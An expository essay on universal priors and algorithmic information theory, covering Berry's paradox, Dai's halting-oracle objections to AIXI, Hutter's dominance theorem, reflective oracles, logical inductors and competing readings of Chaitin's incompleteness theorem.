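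Let P be any prior over whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number for which P(x) is less than 1/3↑↑↑3. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers: 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3³, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents that contains this many threes. Such an x exists because P's values sum to at most one, so only finitely many numbers can have a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 or more. With the simple prior P(n) = 2^(−n) and a threshold of one in a thousand, x is 10. In each case x has a short description, "the smallest number to which P gives less than the threshold". A universal prior should not give such a low probability to something with a short description, but P does. Since P could be any prior, no prior is universal.

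Some readers objected that the description of x must include a description of P, which may be long. The added length makes no practical difference. If P takes a million bits to describe, x takes slightly more, and a prior that halves with every bit should give x a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000), which is still immensely larger than 1/3↑↑↑3. To avoid the argument, P would need a description too long for anyone to write down, since its length in bits would itself be a tower of threes only one level lower than 3↑↑↑3.

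A better objection is that a phrase can describe a number without giving a way to compute it. If P is computable, a program can calculate P(1), P(2) and so on until it finds x. K(x) is then small, so P does treat a simple object as complex. If P is instead the counterpart of M for single objects, which gives x the probability 2^(−K(x)), then x is the smallest number whose Kolmogorov complexity exceeds log₂ 3↑↑↑3. No short program prints x, because if one did, K(x) would be low. The phrase that describes x therefore doesn't provide a way to find it, and there is no reason for a prior over programs to count the phrase.

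Dai agreed that no program could use the description, but asked how we could be sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone build a machine that finds x and shows it to us. A prior over programs is at fault only if simplicity means having a short description of any kind, even one that no program can use. The reason for accepting this definition is that a device like the aliens' might exist. Anyone who finds the original story unconvincing will therefore also find Berry's paradox unconvincing as an objection to the universal prior.

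Demski first suspected that x was not well defined. Truth in a language L can be defined in a richer language, whose own truth can be defined in a still richer one, and so on. Logicians call this the Tarski hierarchy. He thought that x referred to all these levels at once. Dai replied that for any particular P, x is at most one level above P. Demski then asked whether the paradox depends on assuming that shorter descriptions should get more probability, or whether it is enough to require that a universal prior dominate other priors.

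Dai constructs a prior P′ that P does not dominate. For each n = 1, 2, 3, ..., let x_n be the smallest number with P(x_n) < 1/3↑↑↑n. P′ gives x_n the probability 1/3ⁿ. If the x_n are all different, these probabilities sum to one half, and P′ spreads the other half over the remaining numbers in proportion to P. For n = 2, P(x_2) is less than one in 7.6 trillion, while P′(x_2) is 1/9, which is more than 800 billion times as large. The ratio P′(x_n)/P(x_n) grows without limit, so no fixed fraction of P′ is small enough for P to match it everywhere, as dominance requires.

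This proof assumes nothing about simplicity. Every prior fails to dominate some prior at most one level higher. If P is 2^(−K(x)), a halting oracle can find every x_n, because it can determine whether the rising estimates of a number's probability ever pass the threshold. But the proof doesn't show that anyone could use P′.

### The person with a hypercomputer

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that computes functions no Turing machine can compute. In 2009, Dai imagined a person who augments himself with uncomputable physics, and who would therefore have a hypercomputer.

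Such a person could use P′. With P equal to 2^(−K(x)), x_2 is the smallest number whose shortest program has at least 43 bits. If the number drawn is x_2, the person's log-loss is about 3.2 bits, because P′ gave x_2 a probability of 1/9, whereas the log-loss of P is at least 43 bits. If the number is x_3, the difference in bits is too large to write out in digits. P′ has these advantages in worlds where such numbers tend to come up, and does no better than P in other worlds. But there is no limit to how far P's log-loss can exceed that of P′ in the worlds where P′ does well, and the log-loss of P′ is never much higher than P's, because P′ gives almost every number about half the probability that P does and gives the x_n far more, except possibly x_1.

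Dai initially thought that a Bayesian agent could not follow the person's example, because a Bayesian updates its prior on evidence and never replaces it. He therefore suggested that the agent might build a hypercomputer for itself. AIXI could have a motive to do so, because its hypotheses include computable worlds in which a similar-looking machine answers a great many questions correctly, though none in which the machine is right about every program. From Dai's point of view, AIXI would be building the machine for mistaken reasons.

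Dai (2010) argues in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that an agent that maximises expected utility with a prior over Turing machines could never realise that its prior is wrong. People, by contrast, began with no concept of probability, learned to calculate expected values, developed Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then found reasons to doubt the universal prior. Dai finds this ability puzzling, since evolution cannot select for a future need. Perhaps almost all possible minds have it and utility maximisers are exceptions. It could also be a side effect of selection for something else, or luck.

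The comparison is too favourable to people. If a person's thinking is computable, so is the way it would change in response to any evidence or argument. As far as the person has definite probabilities, the ones they would give after each possible history form a single computable prior, and Berry's argument applies to that prior too. Someone who reads about x and decides that it deserves a higher probability is still following the same computable process, which gives too little probability to some other number. People can consider the possibility that a halting oracle exists, which no term in M's mixture expresses, but no reasoner whose probabilities have a definition, human or otherwise, can give every describable possibility a fair share of probability. Dai himself raised the possibility in 2005 that our intuition about induction is flawed.

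### An argument against every prior

Dai stated his demand most precisely in the 2012 discussion. He wanted a method of induction that, for any formal language, gives a positive probability to a device that decides truth in that language. Failing that, he wanted a principled reason to give such devices a probability of zero.

No definable prior can do this for all languages at once. A prior can do it for a given list of languages by reserving half of the probability for a device that decides truth in the first language, a quarter for the next, and so on. But a commenter pointed out that truth for all the languages on the list taken together is not expressible in any of them, so a device that decided it would get no probability. Dai agreed that Tarski's theorem causes trouble for more than generalisations of Solomonoff's method, and said he was satisfied with neither the present method nor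 any improvement he could foresee.

The critics are right that the Tarski and Berry arguments apply to every prior, and so give no reason to replace AIXI's prior with another. The halting box story, however, does distinguish between priors, because programs with a halting oracle can describe the aliens' box and ordinary programs cannot. Someone who thinks a halting oracle is less far-fetched than a device that decides second-order logic can reasonably prefer the larger class of hypotheses, even though that class also leaves something out.

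Another commenter suggested that if such a device turned up, we should redefine "computable" to cover whatever it outputs, since it would have refuted the Church–Turing thesis. Scientists would probably do this, but AIXI could not, because its definition fixes its hypotheses in advance. Dai finds this flexibility missing in AIXI.

Demski told Dai he accepted that people would have to approximate any new prior on a computer, so it could not strictly dominate M. He hoped it might still have other desirable properties, such as explicitly recognizing a halting oracle if the evidence is strong enough. M's log-loss guarantee does not address this hope because, as with the lamp, identical forecasts can go with different beliefs. For the same reason, better forecasts would not be evidence that a prior has the property Demski wanted.

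Dai separately asks whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff's method would do as well as any other agent we could build, even if it lacked what we would consider correct beliefs. He had already devised betting games in 2009 to argue that it would not.

Dai (2025) returns to the subject in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which lists Solomonoff induction among the problems he has tried to make clear to others and links to his 2012 post. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, retells the alien story with aliens who have otherwise proved trustworthy and benevolent, and asks why we should be certain that they are wrong. He believes that the difficulty affects every formal prior he can think of. Dai looked for a better prior, but Matolcsi gives up on defining probabilities through a formal prior. When a question is philosophically confusing, he instead asks which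 bet or action is at stake.

One of Matolcsi's readers suspects that adding oracles to the universal machine would hardly change the probabilities of events, given everything people have observed so far. This is plausible for ordinary evidence, because if the data follow a computable law with a short program, Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error of the priors with and without oracles, and they soon agree. But the two priors could still disagree on evidence like the aliens' box, which people have not yet observed.

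## The case for a larger class of hypotheses

Anyone who wants the aliens' box to have a positive prior probability must add hypotheses to AIXI's class. Adding them need not weaken the guarantee against computable rivals. In the 2009 discussion that Dai opened, Demski pointed out that other uncomputable priors dominate M and so share its guarantee, so the guarantee alone is not a reason to prefer M to them. Using a larger class means assuming less about the world, but its universal predictor may be harder to approximate, and every class proposed so far still excludes some hypotheses.

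### Programs that revise their output

The programs behind M can't change a symbol once they have written it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) drops this rule. Schmidhuber calls a sequence describable if a finite program can write it while changing each symbol only finitely many times. The answers to all halting questions form such a sequence. A program can start with a 0 for every program on a list, run them all in parallel, and change the nth symbol to 1 if the nth program stops. Every symbol ends up correct, though someone who reads a 0 can't tell whether it is final. Schmidhuber's example is a universe whose apparently random noise consists of these answers.

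Feeding coin flips to a universal machine that can edit its output without limit gives a prior over describable sequences. But some programs never settle on an output, and no program can identify them, even in the limit. The proof follows the one for the halting problem. A program that runs such a test on its own text can keep switching its output between 0 and 1 while the test's current answer is "settles", and stop switching while the answer is "never settles". Demski noted that this prior, unlike M, is not limit-computable. He suggested approximating it with a theorem prover that looks for proofs that programs settle. This approximation would never count programs that settle but have no proof that they do.

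Schmidhuber also defines a more limited machine, which may edit its output only if the result comes later in alphabetical order. Read as a binary fraction, the output can only increase, so every program's output converges. I call the resulting prior the "rising-output prior"; Schmidhuber's name for it is the universal cumulatively enumerable measure.

The rising-output prior dominates M and is limit-computable. Because outputs never move backwards, a program can approximate from below the probability that the output ends up at or after a given string. The probability that the output begins with a particular string is the difference between two such probabilities, so it is limit-computable. For example, the probability that the output begins with 10 is the probability that it begins with 10 or 11, minus the probability that it begins with 11. A prediction is the quotient of two of these limit-computable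 values, so it is also limit-computable, as are predictions made with M.

The halting answers have a program of this type, since changing a 0 to a 1 always raises the output. The prior therefore gives the whole infinite list a fixed positive probability, and the class includes a hypothesis for a box that works through the list. The digits of Ω also have shorter programs of this type. A program that can't revise its output needs about n bits to print the first n digits, but Schmidhuber shows that a rising-output program needs only a multiple of log₂ n bits, and log₂ n is about 20 for a million digits.

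The prior's omissions are rather odd. A second box that prints 1 for programs that run forever and 0 for programs that stop gives the same information as the first, but its list has probability zero. Read as binary fractions, the two lists add up to exactly 1. If programs could approach both fractions from below, each would supply an upper bound for the other, and both lists would be computable, which they are not. So no rising-output program writes the second list, and Schmidhuber proves that a sequence without such a program has probability zero. Averaging the prior with its mirror image would repair this case but leave other gaps. For every n, Schmidhuber finds strings that take about n bits to describe with rising output but only about log n bits with unlimited editing.

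He does not conclude that the largest prior is the best. The objects that gain most from these extensions take immense time to compute, and he thinks a "speed prior", which favours sequences that programs can compute quickly, may be the most plausible prior for our universe.

### Hutter's theorem and the defence of AIXI's class

A natural next step would be to include every limit-computable law, but Hutter (2003) showed in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* that no limit-computable prior can dominate all such laws. He had proved a version for single objects in 2000, which Schmidhuber printed, and he published the full proofs in 2005.

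Hutter compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures, which differ in how well a program can calculate their values. For each pair of classes, he asks whether some member of one dominates every member of the other. The answers in all 49 cases follow from four facts: M and normalised M are each dominant, no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures, and no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

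The proof of the last fact is Putnam's argument with a halting oracle added. Let ρ be any limit-computable semimeasure. With a halting oracle, one can calculate ρ(x) to any precision ε. For each successive estimate of ρ(x), one uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches for a later estimate more than ε away ever halts. The first estimate for which the program never halts is within ε of ρ(x).

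We can build a sequence by always writing the symbol to which ρ gives the lower probability, within the precision of these calculations. That probability is at most slightly over one half, say 0.6, so ρ gives the first 100 symbols a probability of at most 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. If ν is the measure that gives this sequence probability 1, the ratio of ρ to ν falls towards zero as the sequence grows, so ρ does not dominate ν.

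It remains to show that ν is limit-computable. A program can approximate the halting oracle by simulating each program in question and answering "does not halt" until the simulation halts. Each symbol of the sequence depends on only finitely many of the oracle's answers, so the symbol stops changing once the approximation has those answers right.

This theorem is the best technical defence of AIXI's choice of class. Any countable class has a mixture that dominates it, but the mixture is of little use if no program can converge to its values. Among Hutter's seven classes, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest class with a limit-computable universal prior. If the class were enlarged to all limit-computable laws, no anytime algorithm could converge to the predictor's values.

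The defence is weaker than it looks, because "largest" means only the largest of the seven classes. Hutter acknowledges this and names the class behind Schmidhuber's rising-output prior as a natural larger one. He also says that there is no largest class with a limit-computable universal prior. The diagonal proof shows why. For any such prior ρ, the average of ρ and the measure ν built to defeat it is still limit-computable and dominates both.

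The same trick works for a halting oracle. Averaging M with the measure that puts all its probability on the halting answers produces a limit-computable prior that assigns the aliens' list a probability of at least one half. The weight on that measure can also be made as small as one likes. Acting on such a prior need not be harder either, because a near-optimal agent can ignore rewards beyond some finite horizon and so needs only finitely many limit-computable predictions to choose an action. Hutter's theorem explains why AIXI's class can't contain every limit-computable world, but it gives no reason to exclude this one.

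It is also not obvious why limit-computability should be the boundary. Sterkenburg's point about deadlines implies that a forecaster can't use a limit-computable method as it stands. Someone who accepts an ideal that no one can run may ask why it matters that a program would converge to the ideal's predictions after an unknown time.

### Halting oracles and set theory

A bolder proposal is to accept the loss and let the programs behind the prior consult a halting oracle. For single objects, *Limit complexities revisited [once more]* (2012) defines this prior as the largest semimeasure, up to a constant factor, that a program with a halting oracle can approximate from below. The version for sequences, written M_H here, works the same way.

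M_H covers every limit-computable law, because a halting oracle can compute them all. The halting box has a short program under either labelling of its answers, and so does a coin that lands heads with probability Ω. The class also includes worlds that contain near-optimal AIXI, since that agent is limit-computable. The extra hypotheses do little harm to prediction in ordinary worlds. An oracle machine can run without using its oracle, so M_H is at least a fixed fraction of M, and its total log-loss exceeds M's by at most a constant.

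The drawback is that no program converges to M_H. This follows from Hutter's theorem, since M_H dominates all limit-computable measures. A program would need a halting oracle just to approach M_H's predictions in the limit. More generally, Kusum states that for any ordinary oracle, the best predictor for machines with that oracle makes predictions that those machines cannot compute. Adding a stronger oracle makes those predictions computable, but it also creates a larger class, whose best predictor cannot be computed even with the stronger oracle.

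M_H still excludes a box that solves the halting problem for oracle machines. Even a mixture of such priors, one for each finite level of the arithmetical hierarchy, would exclude a device that decides all statements of arithmetic, because no single level suffices for all of them.

Dai tried to avoid this climb by defining simplicity without computation. In his set-theoretic prior, an object's probability comes from its descriptions in the language of a formal set theory. A description of l symbols from an alphabet of n symbols contributes n^(−l). With a 20-symbol alphabet, a 50-symbol description contributes 20⁻⁵⁰, about as much as a 216-bit program contributes to M. The sum of the contributions is finite if no description is the beginning of another.

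This prior covers halting oracles at every finite level, the device for arithmetic, and AIXI itself, since all of them are definable in set theory. But a description need not provide a method for finding the object, so no program can approximate the prior, even with a halting oracle. Defining the prior also takes more than set theory, because adding up the contributions requires knowing which object each description picks out. That requires a notion of truth for set theory, which by Tarski's theorem cannot be defined within set theory. For the same reason, as Dai acknowledges, the prior assigns probability zero to a device that decides every statement of set theory.

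Another difficulty with the set-theoretic prior is that the usual axioms do not always determine which sequence a description refers to. For example, a short description can specify the sequence that is all 0s if the continuum hypothesis is true and all 1s if it is false. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Two people who accept the same axioms could therefore disagree about the prior. Anyone who uses this prior must believe that there is one definite universe of sets, which is a much stronger commitment than believing that each program either stops or runs forever.

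### Worlds that contain AIXI

A halting oracle lets an agent predict ordinary programs, but not programs that use the same oracle. An agent that uses M_H could therefore represent ordinary AIXI, but not another agent that uses M_H. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other perfectly, one of them would always have a reason to switch. They can't predict each other by running each other's programs, because each program would be running the other, so neither would finish.

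Fallenstein and colleagues replace it with an oracle for questions about probabilities. A query consists of a machine, which may flip coins and use the same oracle, and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the machine prints 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. An oracle is called reflective if it meets these conditions for every machine that is certain to print 0 or 1.

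The random answers prevent a contradiction. For example, a machine could query the oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than one half, and then print 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle answered yes 90% of the time, the machine would print 1 only 10% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists for all machines at once.

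An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions with a single query. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected rewards of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that prints 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half. If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. If the expected rewards are equal, the oracle may answer at random. When several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

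For prediction, the oracle must also handle machines that may print nothing. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer as if the probability of 1 were some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.7. In effect, it divides the missing 0.2 between the two symbols. Assigning the missing probability in this way turns every semimeasure into a measure. Kusum writes that the completed measures form a class with a universal member, and that machines with the oracle can compute that member's predictions to any precision. Neither M nor M_H has this property.

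Putnam's argument fails here because the universal member dominates every machine in the class, including one built to defeat it. Such a machine queries the oracle about the universal member's prediction and prints whichever symbol has the lower probability. Each time the universal member gives the two symbols unequal probabilities, it loses more than one bit and the machine loses none. Dominance allows this only a limited number of times on average. After that, the universal member gives each symbol a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle's comparison is a tie and the machine's output becomes random.

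### The grain of truth

A player can learn to predict opponents if the player's prior gives the opponents' actual strategies a positive probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. It is easy to find a small class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, but hard to find a large one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small class can consist of strategies that cooperate until some chosen date, or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best response to uncertainty about the opponent's date is another strategy of this kind. For richer classes, several papers proved that various kinds of solutions were impossible.

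Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, trace how reflective oracles changed this. The 2015 paper on game theory covered single-round games, and later that year Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extended the method to agents that act over time. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gave the first solution to the grain of truth problem for a rich class of hypotheses. They also proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which was unexpected because the original existence proof gave no procedure for finding an oracle. Their results concerned agents that use Thompson sampling, which pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not correctly state and prove a solution to Kalai and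 Lehrer's original problem, which concerns players who maximise expected reward under all their beliefs.

Wyeth and colleagues supply that solution. Their class contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with such priors eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players who use Thompson sampling also converge to approximate equilibrium in an unknown computable game. For any ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. All these strategies can be limit-computable.

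In November 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* went further by including the agent in its own hypotheses. Its universal agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, using a prior that covers all computable universes and favours simple ones. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so under this prior the agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two identical copies can then cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory recommends defection.

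Reflective oracles also help with partial knowledge. Plain M can fail to learn a rule that covers only some of the data, such as the provable colours of the lamp. The reflective universal predictor succeeds because its class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's own predictions everywhere else. Kusum proves that, for a computable rule of K bits, the expected sum of squared errors is at most ½ ln 2 · K plus a constant, however the rest of the data arise. For a 500-bit rule, this bound is about 173 plus the constant. The result also covers rules that give only probabilities, for which the corresponding question about normalised M remains open.

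### Can a reflective agent represent a halting oracle?

The obvious way to get halting answers from a reflective oracle does not work. Given a program p, one can describe a machine that runs p and prints 1 if p stops, then ask the oracle whether the machine prints 1 with probability greater than one half. If p stops, the oracle answers yes. If p runs forever, the machine prints nothing, and the oracle may divide the missing probability among the possible outputs in any way, so it may also answer yes.

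Hutter's theorem also rules out every other way for machines with a limit-computable reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. If they could solve it, they could compute every limit-computable measure, so the reflective class would contain all these measures and its universal member would dominate them. But that member is itself limit-computable, because machines can calculate its predictions from a limit-computable oracle, and Hutter proved that no limit-computable prior dominates every limit-computable measure. The aliens' box is therefore not among these agents' hypotheses.

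The definition permits other reflective oracles. An oracle could complete the machines above so that it answers no whenever p runs forever, which would let it decide halting. Alternatively, one could start from machines that have a halting oracle and add a reflective oracle for them. An agent with either oracle could represent both the box and agents as powerful as itself, but no program could converge to its predictions.

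Even the limit-computable versions include some uncomputable environments. One example is a box that takes any program and outputs one bit. If the program prints a single bit and stops, the box must output the same bit; otherwise it may output either bit. No program can do this, because a second program could run it on the second program's own text and print the opposite bit. A reflective oracle can do it with one query per program. The class therefore contains a hypothesis for this "matching box", but not for the halting box. The grain-of-truth results mainly add agents of the same kind, all using the same oracle. They do not show that the agent can recognise an arbitrary uncomputable device.

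### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, instead assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. A logical inductor is a computable process that revises these probabilities at each step. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a process exists and that its probabilities converge. The limiting probabilities, P∞, are therefore limit-computable.

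To compare P∞ with M, we add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each standing for a true or false statement that the axioms don't constrain. Let P∞(x) be the probability that the truth values of these statements, in order, begin with the string x. By the strict dominance theorem, there is a constant C > 0 such that P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every string x, but no constant C > 0 such that M(x) ≥ C · P∞(x) for every x. P∞ therefore has all of M's guarantees, up to a constant, and some that M lacks.

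The matching box shows where the difference comes from. For each program that prints a single bit, a sentence says that the corresponding b has that value. These sentences are consistent, and a program can list them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for such a list, the probability P∞ gives to the sentences all being true stays above some fixed positive number, however many of them are included. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that a program fed with coin flips has probability zero of producing a complete list of answers that fits the rule. So M's total probability for the strings that fit the rule falls to zero as they get longer, while P∞'s does not. However large a number one picks, P∞ must therefore give some of these strings more than that many times the probability M gives them.

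By Hutter's theorem, P∞ cannot dominate all limit-computable measures either, but it can express a hypothesis that M cannot. The sentences "b₁ is true exactly if program 1 halts", "b₂ is true exactly if program 2 halts" and so on also form a consistent list. P∞ therefore gives a positive probability to the claim that the statements record a halting oracle's answers, which is close to the explicit recognition that Demski wanted from a prior.

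One can believe this claim without knowing the oracle's answers. Some programs run forever although the axioms do not prove it, and for each of them P∞ gives "it halts" a positive probability. Given the claim about the oracle, the corresponding b is therefore uncertain too. The theorem guarantees a positive probability for the oracle's description, but not for the actual infinite list of its answers, because no program can list exactly the programs that never halt.

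## What Chaitin's theorem says, and two readings of it

A logical inductor stays uncertain about some programs that run forever because the axioms do not prove that they never halt. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and Chaitin later found unprovable truths about Kolmogorov complexity. Chaitin's theorem applies to any consistent formal theory that can express claims about programs and check finite computations. Each such theory has a number L for which it cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x. But K(x) > L is true of all but finitely many strings, because fewer than 2^(L+1) programs have L bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string.

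Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about what L measures. Chaitin takes the theorem to mean that a theory cannot yield more information than its axioms contain. His critics reply that L depends on the choice of universal machine and does not measure a theory's strength.

### The proof

A program can list ZFC's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) > n", then print x and stop. Suppose this program takes 5,000 bits, not counting the number n. The number 6,000 has 13 binary digits. A self-delimiting code for it uses 13 zeros and a one to announce the length, followed by the 13 digits, for a total of 27 bits. The whole program for n = 6,000 therefore has 5,027 bits.

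If ZFC proved "K(x) > 6,000" for some string, the search program would find such a theorem and print the string in it. That string would then have a program of 5,027 bits, although the theorem says that it has none of 6,000 bits or fewer. ZFC could also prove, from the steps of the program's run, that K(x) is at most 5,027, so it would contradict itself. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove "K(x) > 6,000" for any string. The program for n = 5,027 also has 5,027 bits, so the same argument shows that L is at most 5,027. L may be lower, because there may be a shorter search program or another obstacle to such proofs.

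The search program implements Berry's phrase. It has fewer than n bits and is written to print "the first string that ZFC proves to have no program of n bits or fewer". This leads to a contradiction only if such a proof exists, so Berry's paradox becomes an argument that no such proof exists.

The theorem limits only proofs of lower bounds on the complexity of particular strings. If a program prints x, ZFC can prove that K(x) is at most the program's length. ZFC can also prove by counting that most strings of 7,000 bits have complexity above 6,000, but it cannot prove this of any particular string. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives the example of a million coin tosses. He estimates that L is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and universal machine. The chance that the resulting string has complexity 100,000 or less is below 2^(−899,999), yet set theory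 cannot prove that its complexity is higher.

An exercise in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* applies the same idea to "elegant" programs, the shortest programs for their outputs. Suppose a program searches for a proof that some program longer than 6,000 bits is elegant, then runs the program it finds and prints the result. If the searching program is about 5,000 bits long, it prints an output that supposedly requires a program of more than 6,000 bits. Because of this contradiction, a theory can prove only finitely many programs elegant, although every string has an elegant program.

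### How many bits of Ω a theory can prove

Chaitin also proved a limit on what a theory can establish about Ω. The first k bits of Ω determine which programs of up to k bits stop. For example, if Ω begins with the bits 101, it is less than 0.75. Once the running total of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over programs that have stopped reaches 0.625, no other program of three bits or fewer can stop, because it would raise the total to 0.75 or more.

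Many mathematical questions are about whether some search ever succeeds. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true exactly if a program that looks for a counterexample never stops. If that program has 1,000 bits, the first 1,000 bits of Ω determine whether the conjecture is true. Extracting the answer means running all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that have stopped reaches the value given by these bits. For the first k bits, this wait grows faster than any computable function of k, because the longest running time among the programs of up to k bits that stop does too.

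The first k bits of Ω are also almost incompressible. A program given these bits can find all programs of up to k bits that stop, collect their outputs, and print the first string not among them. That string has complexity above k. If the instructions for this procedure take 1,000 bits, the complexity of the first k bits of Ω must exceed k − 1,000. Otherwise, the new string would have a program of k bits or fewer.

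Suppose ZFC proves the values of 6,027 of the first k bits of Ω. A program can list ZFC's theorems until it has found these values, then read the remaining k − 6,027 bits from its input and print all k bits in order. If the search takes 5,000 bits and encoding the number 6,027 takes 27, the program has 5,027 + k − 6,027 = k − 1,000 bits. That is too short to print the first k bits of Ω, so ZFC proves the values of fewer than 6,027 of them. This argument requires ZFC's theorems about Ω to be true, whereas the argument about K(x) required only consistency. A consistent theory can have a false axiom about Ω and so prove wrong values for any number of bits.

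Which bits of Ω ZFC can prove depends on the universal machine. In 2000 Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC proves no bit of Ω, assuming that ZFC proves only true statements about arithmetic. Roughly, the machine sets some programs aside and searches for a ZFC proof about a bit of its own halting probability. If it finds one, it halts on enough of those programs to make the proved value wrong. ZFC would then have proved something false, which the assumption rules out, so no such proof exists and the machine never halts on the programs it set aside.

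Some universal machines also have halting probabilities whose first bits are easy to prove. Suppose a machine ignores every input except those that begin with a million zeros, and runs U on whatever follows the zeros. This machine is universal, and its halting probability is Ω divided by 2^1,000,000. ZFC can prove that the first million bits of this probability are all 0, though these bits contain no useful information about halting.

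### Chaitin's reading

Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, treats a set of axioms as a program that lists theorems, and asks how many bits of axioms are needed to prove a given set of theorems. He writes that in some circumstances "one only gets out of a set of axioms what one puts in". In those circumstances, axioms with fewer than t bits cannot prove a set of theorems that contains t bits of information.

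Chaitin's main example is the task of identifying all strings of complexity at most n, along with their exact complexities. He shows that this requires at least n − c bits of axioms, where c is a constant, and that n + c bits are enough. They are enough because an axiom can give the number of programs of up to n bits that stop. This number is less than 2^(n+1), so it can be written with n + 1 bits. Someone who knows it can run all these programs until that many have stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. However, Chaitin shows that the proofs are enormously long unless one adopts nearly all the desired theorems as axioms, which takes an enormous number of bits.

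An axiom of this kind would also settle many colours of the lamp that shines green when an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Suppose an axiom gives the number of green flashes among the first million. One can then search for solutions until that many equations have one, and conclude that the rest have none. A number up to a million has at most 20 binary digits, so the axiom takes only about 20 bits. A million answers can therefore contain very little information in Chaitin's sense.

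Chaitin describes another family of equations for which no such saving is possible. The ith question asks whether a certain equation has solutions for infinitely many values of one of its variables. A search can confirm solutions for particular values, but it can never confirm that there are infinitely many such values, so knowing the number of "yes" answers doesn't help. Chaitin reports that answering the first n questions takes close to n bits of axioms for large n, so a theory can do little better than include the answers among its axioms.

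Chaitin argues that if some truths do not follow from simpler principles, a mathematician may reasonably adopt a new axiom because it organises many observations, as a physicist adopts a new law. He says this helps to justify number theorists' use of unproved hypotheses, such as Riemann's about the distribution of prime numbers. But a hypothesis can resist proof for more than a century and still be provable from existing axioms. The conjecture that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ dates from 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 without any new axiom. Chaitin's theorem guarantees that some truths need new axioms, but it doesn't identify them among the open problems that interest mathematicians.

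### The critics' reading

Michiel van Lambalgen, Don Fallis and Panu Raatikainen each criticised Chaitin's interpretation between 1989 and 1998. Raatikainen concluded that the limit L reflects how one codes Turing machines and does not measure a theory's power.

For example, the machine that requires a million zeros adds exactly a million bits to the complexity of every string. ZFC can prove this, so it proves that every string has a complexity of at least a million bits on that machine. L rises by a million although ZFC has not changed.

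Another machine makes L tiny. If its input begins with 0, it runs U on the rest. If its input begins with 1, it reads a number n, searches for a ZFC proof that some string has complexity above n on this very machine, and prints that string. By a standard result, a machine can contain a description of itself. The self-delimiting code for n = 10 takes nine bits, so the whole input, including the leading 1, has ten. If ZFC proved that some string had complexity above 10, this ten-bit input would print such a string, which is a contradiction. L is therefore at most 10 for ZFC and for every weaker theory, including Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The machine is not obviously unreasonable, since each string's complexity on it is at most one bit higher than on U.

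A defender can fix one machine in advance. Chaitin compares this choice to choosing a standard of measurement. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote a remark by Kolmogorov that supports this approach. He expected the complexities that different "reasonable" machines assign to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That error is small for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but not when comparing theories, because a few hundred bits may be enough to state an axiom that makes a theory much stronger.

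Fixing the machine doesn't make L a measure of the information in the axioms, either. For example, we could add a symbol R to ZFC, along with a million axioms that specify whether each whole number up to a million has the property R, with coin flips deciding the answers. The new theory contains about a million more bits of information than ZFC, but it proves nothing new about programs, because every proof would still work in plain ZFC if we replaced R with a table of the coin flips. L is therefore the same. The length of the axioms gives an upper bound on L, up to a constant, but L can be far below that bound.

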